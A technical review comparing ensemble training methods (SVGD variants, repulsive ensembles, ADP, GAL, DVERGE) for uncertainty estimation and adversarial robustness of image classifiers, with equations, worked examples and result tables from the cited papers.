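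Larger networks have many more of these copies. Their number is at least the product of the factorials of the hidden-layer widths, according to *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023). For three hidden layers of 100 units, that is more than $10^{473}$. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) also covers scaling, where doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every prediction unchanged. The usual Gaussian prior gives swapped copies equal probability, so the posterior has a huge number of identically shaped peaks for the same function, as Rochussen (2024) points out in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

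Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* that SVGD could give ensemble members different weights that all compute the same function. The members would be well spread over the weight posterior, but averaging them would be no better than using one. In a toy regression problem, weight-space methods estimated uncertainty well when the hidden layers had 5 units but collapsed onto a single function when they had 100. Fading repulsion between members could also cause this collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from symmetry in the weights.

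*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared sets of four small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The members of a deep ensemble, which are trained independently, differed substantially in both weights and predictions. The members of BatchEnsemble, a method that saves memory by sharing most weights between the networks, hardly differed in either. A plain deep ensemble therefore already makes diverse predictions, and repulsion between predictions is useful only if it improves on that diversity.

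### Three updates and a Jacobian

To compare predictions, run every member on the same batch of $B$ images and let $f_i$ stand for all of member $i$'s outputs. The RBF kernel on predictions is then

$$k(f_i, f_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{hB}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\|f_i(x_b) - f_j(x_b)\|^2\right)$$

The version printed by D'Angelo and colleagues lacks the minus sign. This looks like a misprint, because without it similarity would grow as the predictions moved apart, and the "repulsion" would pull members together. The repulsive force they write just below has the right sign. They tested the kernel on both logits (the raw scores) and the probabilities computed from them.

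The kernel determines how the outputs should move, but training can only change the weights. The Jacobian $J_i$ is a table of how much each of member $i$'s outputs changes when each of its weights changes. Multiplying a desired change in the outputs by the transpose, $J_i^\top$, gives a change in the weights that moves the outputs roughly in that direction. Ordinary backpropagation does the same calculation.

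Wang and colleagues' method, function-space SVGD or f-SVGD, applies the SVGD formula to the outputs and converts the result using the Jacobian of the member being updated:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J_i^\top\left[k(f_i, f_j)\,\nabla_{f_j}\log p(f_j \mid D) + \nabla_{f_j} k(f_i, f_j)\right]$$

D'Angelo and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The first, fw-SVGD, has the same formula with $J_j$ in place of $J_i$, so each term passes through the Jacobian of the member it came from. The second is a hybrid, h-SVGD, which compares weights when it mixes the members' gradients and compares predictions when it pushes them apart:

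$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[k(\theta_i, \theta_j)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\log \pi(\theta_j) + \nabla_{\theta_j} k(f_i, f_j)\right]$$

The hybrid uses two different kernels because two members with similar predictions may have very different weights, in which case one member's weight gradient is of little use to the other. However, with two different kernels, the hybrid no longer has SVGD's convergence guarantee.

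D'Angelo and colleagues argue that f-SVGD treats the map from weights to outputs as if it had the same slope everywhere, which is a bad approximation for a large network. But in both fw-SVGD and the hybrid, all the repulsion on a member comes through other members' Jacobians, $J_j$, which can leave the member's output unchanged. Suppose network B has drifted slightly and now outputs 6.01 at $x = 1$, so repulsion should lower network A's output. With the weights in the order $(w_1, w_2, v_1, v_2)$, A's Jacobian is (3, 0, 2, 0) and B's is close to (0, 3, 0, 2). Subtracting 0.01 times A's own Jacobian from A's weights lowers its output from 6 to 5.87. Subtracting 0.01 times B's changes only A's second unit, which is inactive at $x = 1$, so the output stays at 6.

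Wang and colleagues had already raised this objection and tested a prediction kernel inside weight-space SVGD, which is essentially fw-SVGD. The prediction kernel made little difference on three regression datasets. On Yacht, for example, the average log loss was 1.20 with the prediction kernel, 1.23 with the weight kernel and 1.01 with f-SVGD.

f-SVGD has a practical advantage too, since members on different processors need to exchange only their outputs and related signals, rather than millions of weights. Its main inconvenience is the prior. The usual prior is a distribution over weights, and f-SVGD needs the gradient of the distribution over functions that it implies. Nobody can write that down exactly for an ordinary network, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian process, and D'Angelo and colleagues used a numerical estimator.

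The stochastic versions add Gaussian noise at every step. For step size $\eta$, the noise in each weight has covariance $2\eta\,k/n$ between members $i$ and $j$, so similar members get similar noise. The convergence proof requires a positive definite kernel matrix. A prediction kernel breaks this condition if two members compute the same function, because the matrix then has two identical rows. D'Angelo and colleagues expect repulsion to prevent that. They can't guarantee that the posterior is the only distribution the stochastic hybrid could settle into.

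### What the experiments found

The benefit is clearest on toy problems. D'Angelo and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 90 points in two clusters separated by a gap. Many different curves fit the data equally well in the gap, so a good ensemble's predictions should vary widely there. The predictions of deep ensembles and weight-space SVGD varied too little. The methods that push predictions apart came close to the results of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the reference.

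The image experiments used 50 networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on FashionMNIST, and 20 ResNet32 networks (a standard convolutional design) on CIFAR-10. The results are averages over five random seeds. As before, the unfamiliar images were MNIST digits for FashionMNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10.

Calibration error is the average gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy. The detection score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a random ordinary test image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty here is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

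| FashionMNIST, no added noise | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement ratio | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 88.86% | 0.013 | 7.57 | 0.938 |
| f-SVGD | 87.78% | 0.067 | 7.77 | 0.974 |
| fw-SVGD, logits | 88.79% | 0.021 | 7.30 | 0.948 |
| fw-SVGD, probabilities | 88.51% | 0.010 | 7.78 | 0.958 |
| Hybrid, logits | 89.08% | 0.011 | 7.84 | 0.959 |
| Hybrid, probabilities | 88.87% | 0.016 | 7.58 | 0.931 |

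| CIFAR-10, no added noise | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement ratio | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 85.43% | 0.064 | 1.53 | 0.854 |
| f-SVGD | 81.95% | 0.208 | 1.47 | 0.782 |
| fw-SVGD, logits | 85.23% | 0.071 | 1.46 | 0.852 |
| fw-SVGD, probabilities | 85.36% | 0.070 | 1.41 | 0.843 |
| Hybrid, logits | 85.23% | 0.064 | 1.48 | 0.853 |
| Hybrid, probabilities | 85.25% | 0.069 | 1.54 | 0.861 |

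On FashionMNIST, the hybrid on logits raised the detection score by 0.021 and f-SVGD raised it by 0.036, both far larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.001. But f-SVGD was less accurate and had five times the calibration error. The hybrid's accuracy gain of 0.22 points is larger than the variation between seeds, but amounts to only 22 more correct images out of 10,000.

On CIFAR-10, little of the hybrid's advantage over the deep ensemble remains. The hybrid on probabilities had a slightly higher disagreement ratio, 1.537 against 1.527, but the difference is smaller than the 0.012 uncertainty in the ensemble's figure. The differences in calibration are also within the noise. The detection gain of 0.007 is only about one and a half times the combined uncertainty, and the hybrid was slightly less accurate.

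The best version of the hybrid also differed between datasets. The version on logits did best on FashionMNIST and roughly tied with the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. The version on probabilities did best on CIFAR-10 but was worse than the ensemble at detection on FashionMNIST. Someone choosing a version in advance could easily have done the extra work without improving on the deep ensemble.

Adding noise helped more on CIFAR-10. The noisy hybrid on probabilities reached 86.67% accuracy and a detection score of 0.890, while the noisy method without repulsion was less accurate and scored 0.861 on detection. However, noisy SVGD with the ordinary weight kernel was as accurate as the hybrid and scored 0.878 on detection, so comparing predictions accounts for less than half of the detection gain and none of the accuracy gain. The hybrid's calibration error was also higher, at 0.220 against 0.065 without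 repulsion, but its log loss improved, so whether its probabilities got better depends on the measure.

Wang and colleagues' own results for f-SVGD look stronger, mostly because of the baselines. With 20 members, f-SVGD had a lower error than weight-space SVGD on six of eight regression datasets and tied on the other two, but the comparison didn't include an independently trained ensemble. On CIFAR-10, where they did include one, it was slightly more accurate than f-SVGD (93.7% against 93.4%), with eight ResNet-32 members each. A single network reached 92.5%.

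### Repulsion without mixing the gradients

Repulsive deep ensembles keep SVGD's repulsion but drop its mixing of gradients. In their weight-space form, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, use the update

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\left[\nabla\log\pi(\theta_i) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i, \theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i, \theta_j)}\right]$$

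Each member follows its own gradient, as in a deep ensemble. The fraction estimates the direction in which the members get denser, and the minus sign moves member $i$ in the opposite direction. With infinitely many members and an exact density estimate, the members' distribution converges to the posterior. The word "Bayesian" in the title refers to that limit, but 20 ResNets are far from it. The function-space version puts the kernel on predictions and uses each member's own Jacobian.

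These are the CIFAR-10 results for 20-member ensembles, using the simplest density estimate. In hyper-deep ensembles, another baseline, members are trained independently with different regularisation strengths and no repulsion.

| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Disagreement ratio | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 85.55% | 1.67 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 84.74% | 1.69 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
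| Repulsion between weights | 85.90% | 1.66 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion between predictions | 84.89% | 1.75 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Repulsion between predictions increased predictive diversity, but accuracy fell by 0.66 points and detection of unfamiliar images by entropy got much worse. Detection by the members' disagreement improved to 0.758, still far below the 0.843 that a plain ensemble achieved with entropy. D'Angelo and Fortuin acknowledge that the plain ensemble was best at detection by entropy, but they claim in their table caption that all their methods improve on deep ensembles in accuracy and diversity. These CIFAR-10 results contradict that claim.

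The method did better on FashionMNIST, where repulsion between predictions raised the disagreement ratio from 6.39 to 6.89 and detection by entropy from 0.958 to 0.971, with slightly better accuracy. But the hyper-deep ensemble, which varies one training setting, gave about the same benefit, with a higher disagreement ratio (7.06) and a slightly lower detection score (0.968).

Training details can matter more than any of these methods. The deep ensemble baseline on FashionMNIST scored 88.86% in the first paper and 91.12% in the second, with the same architecture and number of members. On CIFAR-10, f-SVGD rose from 81.95% to 84.51%, and its calibration error fell from 0.208 to 0.049, the same as the plain ensemble's. It was trained for 35,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 in the first paper, and for 50,000 steps at 0.00025 in the second. Undertraining therefore seems to explain most of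 its poor first result better than the Jacobian does.

Later work mostly fits this picture. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) says that repelling predictions directly has brought little improvement over deep ensembles, and it repels the members' input gradients instead. It reports better accuracy and calibration than deep ensembles on perturbed images. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested a different method, ensembles of Bayesian networks, and found a familiar trade-off. These ensembles did better on unfamiliar data, but sufficiently large plain ensembles consistently beat them on ordinary data.

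Results are better in physics. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) applied repulsion to networks that solve differential equations, pushing apart both their solutions and their estimates of the equation's unknown parameters. The predictions agreed well with Monte Carlo baselines where those were available. These problems are closer to the toy regression problems than to classifying photographs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that users can tune the strength of the repulsion, although the theory fixes it at 1. It also notes that plain deep ensembles remain among the most widely used methods, even in physics.

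### Training images and attacked images

All the image experiments above use natural images. An attacker searches for an altered image that fools the ensemble, and repulsion on training images may have little effect on the ensemble's predictions for such an image.

Ensemble members that make different predictions on an image don't necessarily have different input gradients there. Suppose two members classify a training image correctly, with margins of 0.5 and 0.7. The kernel measures this difference in their outputs. But if brightening the same pixels lowers both margins by 0.1 per step, eight steps take them to −0.3 and −0.1, and both members are wrong. Conversely, two members could give identical outputs on the training image, with margins of 0.6, while brightening those pixels lowers one margin and raises the other. This pair is harder to fool with that change, but the kernel measures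 no difference between the members, so the repulsion between them is zero.

D'Angelo and Fortuin compute the kernel on batches of training images. Wang and colleagues also allow inputs from a distribution the designer chooses, such as a smoothed version of the training data, but their guarantee covers only inputs that this distribution can produce. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes repulsive last-layer ensembles, whose members share all but their final layers and which also use a chosen set of "repulsion samples". The designer has to pick these inputs during training, before the attacker picks altered images from a 3,072-dimensional region around each CIFAR-10 picture.

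Repulsion can still affect predictions on inputs where it was not applied. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's experiment, it raised the disagreement ratio for house numbers even though the training set contained none. D'Angelo and colleagues found that their function-based methods kept more of their accuracy on blurred images. But nobody chose either set of images to fool the ensembles, so better uncertainty estimates and accuracy on them do not measure adversarial robustness. An attacker can search for images on which the members agree on the wrong answer, and for images that also produce confident predictions if the defender flags uncertain ones.

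Wang and colleagues tested robustness directly, and f-SVGD beat a plain ensemble of equal size on attacked CIFAR-10 images. However, the attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single white-box gradient step. They used a repeated-step attack only on MNIST, where they compared f-SVGD with weight-space SVGD and a dropout method, but not with a deep ensemble. A defence can survive a single step just because the gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, so the CIFAR-10 result could reflect gradient masking rather than real robustness.

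## Adaptive diversity promoting: spreading the scores of the wrong classes

Repulsion between predictions acts on every score, including the score for the right class, where good members should agree. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. The ADP objective leaves out the right class and trains the members to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes.

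Older definitions of ensemble diversity measured whether members made different errors. That suits weak classifiers, which make many errors. But a modern network gets nearly all its training images right, so making its errors differ from the other members' mostly means adding new ones. The scores of the wrong classes can vary more freely. If a network gives the correct class, "cat", a probability of 0.70, it can divide the other 0.30 among the wrong classes in any way and still predict cat. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class.

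Pang and colleagues expected this freedom to help against attacks because an adversarial example has to be assigned to some wrong class. If one member's second choice is dog and another's is fox, a perturbation that makes the first member answer "dog" may not work on the second.

### The loss

Suppose there are $K$ members and $L$ classes, and $F^k$ is the list of probabilities from member $k$. For an image with the correct label $y$, delete the $y$-th entry of each list and rescale the rest to length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}$, and the ensemble diversity is

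$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(\tilde{M}^\top \tilde{M})$$

The full training loss for the image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\bar{F}) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}$$

The sum adds up the ordinary cross-entropy of every member. $\bar{F}$ is the averaged prediction, and $\mathcal{H}(\bar{F}) = -\sum_j \bar{F}_j \log \bar{F}_j$ is its entropy. Training minimises the loss, so the two minus signs reward entropy and diversity. *Two is Better than One* (2025) has a plus sign in front of the last term, which would reward members for agreeing, so the original paper is the better source for implementing ADP.

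The members have to train together, as in SVGD, but the extra computation is small because the determinant involves only a $K \times K$ matrix. With five members, an epoch took 227 seconds instead of 204.

### The determinant for two members

With two members, the matrix $\tilde{M}^\top \tilde{M}$ has ones on the diagonal and the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two vectors everywhere else, so

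$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2$$

The example below shows the scores for cat, dog and fox that two pairs of members assign to a picture of a cat. The loss uses the settings from the original experiments, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| | Nearly parallel | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.70, 0.30, 0.00) |
| Member B | (0.70, 0.19, 0.11) | (0.70, 0.00, 0.30) |
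| A's wrong-class vector, length 1 | (0.894, 0.447) | (1, 0) |
| B's wrong-class vector, length 1 | (0.865, 0.501) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine | 0.99813 | 0 |
| Determinant | 0.0037 | 1 |
| Log of the determinant | −5.59 | 0 |
| Full loss | 1.90 | −0.92 |

All four members assign the same probability to the correct class, so the cross-entropy is the same for both pairs. Almost all of the difference in loss comes from the determinant.

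The two vectors are the sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is the square of its area. The nearly parallel pair forms a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.061, while the orthogonal pair forms a square with an area of 1. The vectors of three members are the edges of a slanted box, and the determinant is the square of its volume. The box is flat, with zero volume, if one member's vector is a mixture of the other two, even when no two members are alike.

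The box is also flat whenever there are more members than wrong classes, because the vectors can't all be linearly independent. Pang and colleagues timed ADP on a 20-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes for each image. The determinant is zero whatever the members predict, so that run measured how long ADP takes but couldn't have produced any of the diversity ADP is meant to promote.

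### Why the entropy term is there

Because the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the diversity reward can reach its maximum even when the members give the wrong classes almost no probability. For example, one member could give dog a probability of 0.0001 and another could give fox 0.0001, with nearly all the remaining probability on the right class. Pang and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 0$, the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the right class, as it is without ADP.

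The entropy term closes the loophole by making certainty costly. On its own it works like label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. The optimal probability of the right class, $\bar{F}_y$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\bar{F}_y} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\log\frac{\bar{F}_y\,(L-1)}{1-\bar{F}_y}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, three members and ten classes, this probability is about 0.59, much lower than an ordinary network assigns to the correct class on its training images.

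The determinant then controls how each member spreads its remaining 0.41 over the wrong classes. When these classes divide evenly among the members, as they do here, each member gets a different set, putting about 0.14 on each of three classes and nothing on the other six. These sets can differ between two pictures of the same class, which is why the method is called "adaptive".

### The original results

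Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes). Their baseline was a plain ensemble of the same size and design, so the number of members can't explain the differences between the two.

ADP made the individual members less accurate but the ensemble slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the members' error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, while the ensemble's fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. On CIFAR-100, the members' error rates rose from about 36% to about 40%, while the ensemble's fell from 30.35% to 29.80%. So the claim that diversity on wrong classes doesn't reduce accuracy holds only for the ensemble as a whole.

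The white-box results on CIFAR-10 looked impressive. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and MIM adds momentum to BIM. All three attacks used ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit in size. The limits are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and a limit of 0.01 is about a third of the common 8/255.

| Attack | Limit | Plain ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
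| One gradient step | 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| BIM | 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| MIM | 0.01 | 23.8% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

ADP also helped under three attacks for which the size of the change is measured differently. Under PGD, accuracy on MNIST rose from 6.3% to 41.0% with changes limited to 0.15, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 11.7% to 18.3% with changes limited to 0.01. Pang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to numerical problems, since each score is tiny when there are 99 wrong classes.

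The entropy term, which doesn't compare members with one another, accounts for 79% to 91% of the improvement in the table, depending on the row. This doesn't cleanly separate the effect of lower confidence from that of diversity, because the entropy term alone also made the members much more diverse by the determinant measure. Ordinary label smoothing would have lowered the members' confidence without training them to differ, but the experiments didn't include an ensemble that used it.

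ADP's advantage also shrank with more members. Going from three members to five raised the plain ensemble's accuracy under PGD at 0.01 from 23.4% to 37.4%, while ADP's fell from 48.4% to 44.2%, so the gap narrowed from 25 points to 7. Pang and colleagues present the five-member test as evidence that ADP still works when the wrong classes don't divide evenly, and ADP does still win. But adding two members to the plain ensemble raised its accuracy by more than half as much as ADP had with three members.

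Adding ADP to adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD and from 27.8% to 34.0% under BIM, both at a perturbation limit of 0.02.

### The re-test

Two patterns in these results led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect that the attacks had stopped before converging. First, under the most damaging of the repeated-step attacks at 0.02, ADP without adversarial training kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for the adversarially trained ensemble. That would be remarkable for a method that never sees an attacked image during training. Second, BIM tended to lower accuracy more than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start.

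PGD probably did worse than BIM because of the step size. Ten steps of a tenth of the limit can change a pixel value by at most the limit. BIM starts from the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the allowed range. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel value that starts halfway from its original value to the upper limit can get at most halfway to the lower limit.

Tramèr and colleagues took the released code and trained weights for the strongest CIFAR-10 ensemble and attacked it at a limit of 0.01, improving the attack one change at a time:

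| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original paper | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The first change alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so it had converged by then. The attack by Brendel and Bethge starts from an image the ensemble already misclassifies, here one made with a much larger limit of 0.15, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. It can succeed easily on images that are hard to attack with PGD.

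None of these changes involved a new technique or a special loss aimed at the diversity term. The original paper used seven attacks, but BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

The re-test covered only this ensemble, not the version with adversarial training. But ADP alone has no robustness on CIFAR-10 at this limit.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences they attacked. All but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply, so Pang and colleagues either accepted the result or didn't answer. One of them, Jun Zhu, later co-wrote *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which cites ADP among the ensemble defences whose robustness standard attacks still overestimate.

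The best defence of ADP is probably a caveat from Tramèr and colleagues, who don't claim that the techniques they broke are worthless. Some version of these techniques might improve robustness, but showing that would require a strong adaptive evaluation.

### Where the argument failed

ADP reduced transfer between members. Pang and colleagues built adversarial examples on one member and tried them on the others, and the examples fooled those members less often than in a plain ensemble. But a white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the whole ensemble and look for one change to the input that lowers the score of the right class in every member.

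The orthogonal pair in the table had the highest possible diversity. Suppose that brightening a few pixels lowers the "cat" score by 0.40 in both members, and that the lost probability goes to the wrong class each member already scored highest. The scores become (0.30, 0.70, 0.00) and (0.30, 0.00, 0.70). Their average is (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), so the ensemble no longer predicts "cat". Its determinant is still exactly 1, because the two members put all their wrong-class probability on different classes.

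A stronger version of the argument is that disagreement protects the ensemble by splitting the probability given to wrong classes. If three members spread their leftover probability evenly over nine wrong classes, the right class wins the average until its probability drops below 0.10, compared with 0.50 if they all put the leftover on one class. This protection depends on the members staying spread out under attack, but ADP, like repulsion between predictions, rewards the spread only on training images. An attacker can pick one wrong class and raise its probability in all three members, including those that gave it none on the original image.

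Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, built an attack that weights each member's gradient by how easy that member is to attack. When the ensemble averages raw scores, the attack can fool ADP ensembles while most of the members still have the right answer, because a few badly wrong members can outweigh the rest. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.02, the attack reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences they tested to 0% or close to it.

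Yu, Gao and Xu also attribute the inflated results to gradient masking, since averaging probabilities can flatten the gradient and the gradients of diverse members can cancel out. Tramèr and colleagues had seen nothing in ADP's loss that should cause masking. Whatever the cause, an ordinary short attack greatly overestimates ADP's robustness.

### ADP as a baseline

Later researchers mostly use ADP as a comparison. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested it against attacks without white-box access because those attacks rely on the transfer that ADP is meant to prevent. By 2025 and 2026, related-work sections routinely listed it, as in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), usually alongside methods that target the members' gradients or shared weaknesses.

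*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined ADP with adversarial training and tested it at a limit of 0.031, three times the limit in the re-test. An ensemble of three ResNet-20 members reached 84.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 45.98% under 20-step PGD and to 36.05% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of stronger attacks that includes Square Attack. The 10-point gap between the two attacks was the largest of any method in the comparison, so PGD still overstates ADP's robustness. ADP ranked fifth of the six earlier methods under AutoAttack, and the best of them reached 47.71%.

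In a separate test of their own method's components, Li and colleagues also trained three ResNet-20s adversarially with no diversity term. This ensemble had 56.36% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 10 points more than the one with ADP, and slightly better clean accuracy. ADP may not explain the whole gap, because its members shared one optimiser while the others had one each. But the comparison gives no sign that spreading the wrong-class scores improves adversarial training.

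## Training members not to share weaknesses

ADP shapes the scores of the wrong classes on training images, in the hope that attacks will transfer less between members. Three other methods target transfer more directly. Gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises members whose losses rise in the same input directions. DVERGE trains each member on images that exploit the other members' weaknesses. Like GAL, TRS makes the members' gradients dissimilar, but it also requires each member's loss to change smoothly with the input. All three assume that an ensemble will be hard to fool if an adversarial example for one member rarely works on another.

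### Gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, measure how similar two members' weaknesses are by the angle between their input gradients. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of two members' losses on the same image, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and member A's loss gradient is (3, 4). If member B's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine between them is 24/25, or 0.96, so a small step along A's gradient raises B's loss almost as much as A's. If B's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and the same step leaves B's loss essentially unchanged. If B's gradient is (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, and any small change that raises A's loss lowers B's.

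For a larger ensemble, the natural quantity to reduce is the highest cosine among all the pairs. But a maximum isn't a smooth function, which slows training, so Kariyappa and Qureshi use a smooth approximation:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(g_a, g_b)\right)$$

The training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times this penalty. Training also required replacing the ordinary ReLU units with "leaky" ones, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLUs made many entries of the gradients zero, which made the penalty less effective.

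With two members, GAL is the cosine between their gradients, which can be as low as −1. Five members can't oppose one another as strongly, because the average pairwise cosine among $N$ vectors is never below $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.25 for five. This matters because only opposing gradients force an $\ell_\infty$ attacker to choose between members.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested five-member ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using only transfer attacks. The attacker knew the architecture and training data, trained a separate five-member ensemble, and built the adversarial examples against it. The CIFAR-10 results below are for ResNet-20 members under the most damaging of five attacks at each limit. "Ensemble adversarial training" here means training on one-step adversarial examples generated from a fixed, previously trained network.

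| CIFAR-10, five ResNet-20s | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack, limit 0.03 | Transfer attack, limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL helped a lot, but ensemble adversarial training helped more and lowered clean accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 4.9 for GAL. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3, GAL raised accuracy under the worst attack from 0.7% to 16.9%.

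Some of the gain may come from noise. Kariyappa and Qureshi added noisy copies of the images to the training data so that the gradients would also differ around each image, but they describe this step only for the diverse ensembles. If they trained the plain ensemble without the noise, the comparison can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of training for diversity.

The GAL paper didn't run a white-box attack or measure how often adversarial examples transfer between members. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did both, and GAL performed much worse. In a three-member GAL ensemble, more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between the first two members at a perturbation limit of 0.03. Under a white-box attack with a limit of 0.01, the ensemble kept 9.3% accuracy. So GAL did not reliably achieve even the low transfer it was designed for.

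### DVERGE

Yang and colleagues build on a theory about why adversarial examples transfer. According to this theory, image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and a tiny perturbation can change them. Networks learn these "non-robust features" because the features improve accuracy. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same ones, so an attack that alters those features fools them all.

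DVERGE extracts these features from one member and trains the other members not to rely on them. Suppose $x$ is a picture of a dog and $x_s$ is a picture of a ship. For member $i$, the program searches for an image close to the ship that produces the same response as the dog in one of the member's hidden layers, $h_i$:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_z \|h_i(z) - h_i(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

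The result still looks like a ship to a person, but member $i$ will probably label it "dog". Every other member then trains to label it "ship". The loss for member $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)$$

where $y_s$ is the correct label of the ship picture. An earlier version of the objective rewarded the other members for having a high loss on the label "dog". That reward has no upper limit, so training could diverge.

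The full procedure is a round robin:

1. Train all the members normally on clean images.
2. At the start of each epoch, pick a hidden layer at random.
3. For each batch of images, draw a second batch at random to serve as the source images.
4. For each member, create the distilled images with ten steps of PGD with momentum.
5. Update each member once, using the images distilled from all the others and the source images' labels.
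6. Continue with the next batch.

DVERGE trains each ensemble member on attacks against the other members, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses attacks against the network being trained. A member can therefore keep a weakness as long as the others don't share it. This lets members still use some non-robust features, which helps accuracy on clean inputs.

DVERGE and adversarial training are still very close. Each DVERGE member is constantly trained on adversarial images, which in a three-member ensemble can differ from the originals by up to 0.07, more than twice the usual 8/255. Training three ResNet-20s took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training, 7.5 for GAL and 1 for a plain ensemble.

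DVERGE also makes the members more robust individually. When Yang and colleagues distilled from a fixed layer, using a shallow one gave each member noticeably better resistance to white-box attacks. They credit both the stronger members and the lower transfer of attacks between them for the ensemble's robustness to transfer attacks. The gain over a plain ensemble therefore can't be attributed to diversity alone.

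The reduction in transfer is large. At a limit of 0.03, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one of the three DVERGE members also fooled another, against 60–70% for ADP. But low transfer did little to stop an attacker with full access at the same limit:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 members | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 | White-box attack, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
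| Plain, 3 members | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Plain, 8 members | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
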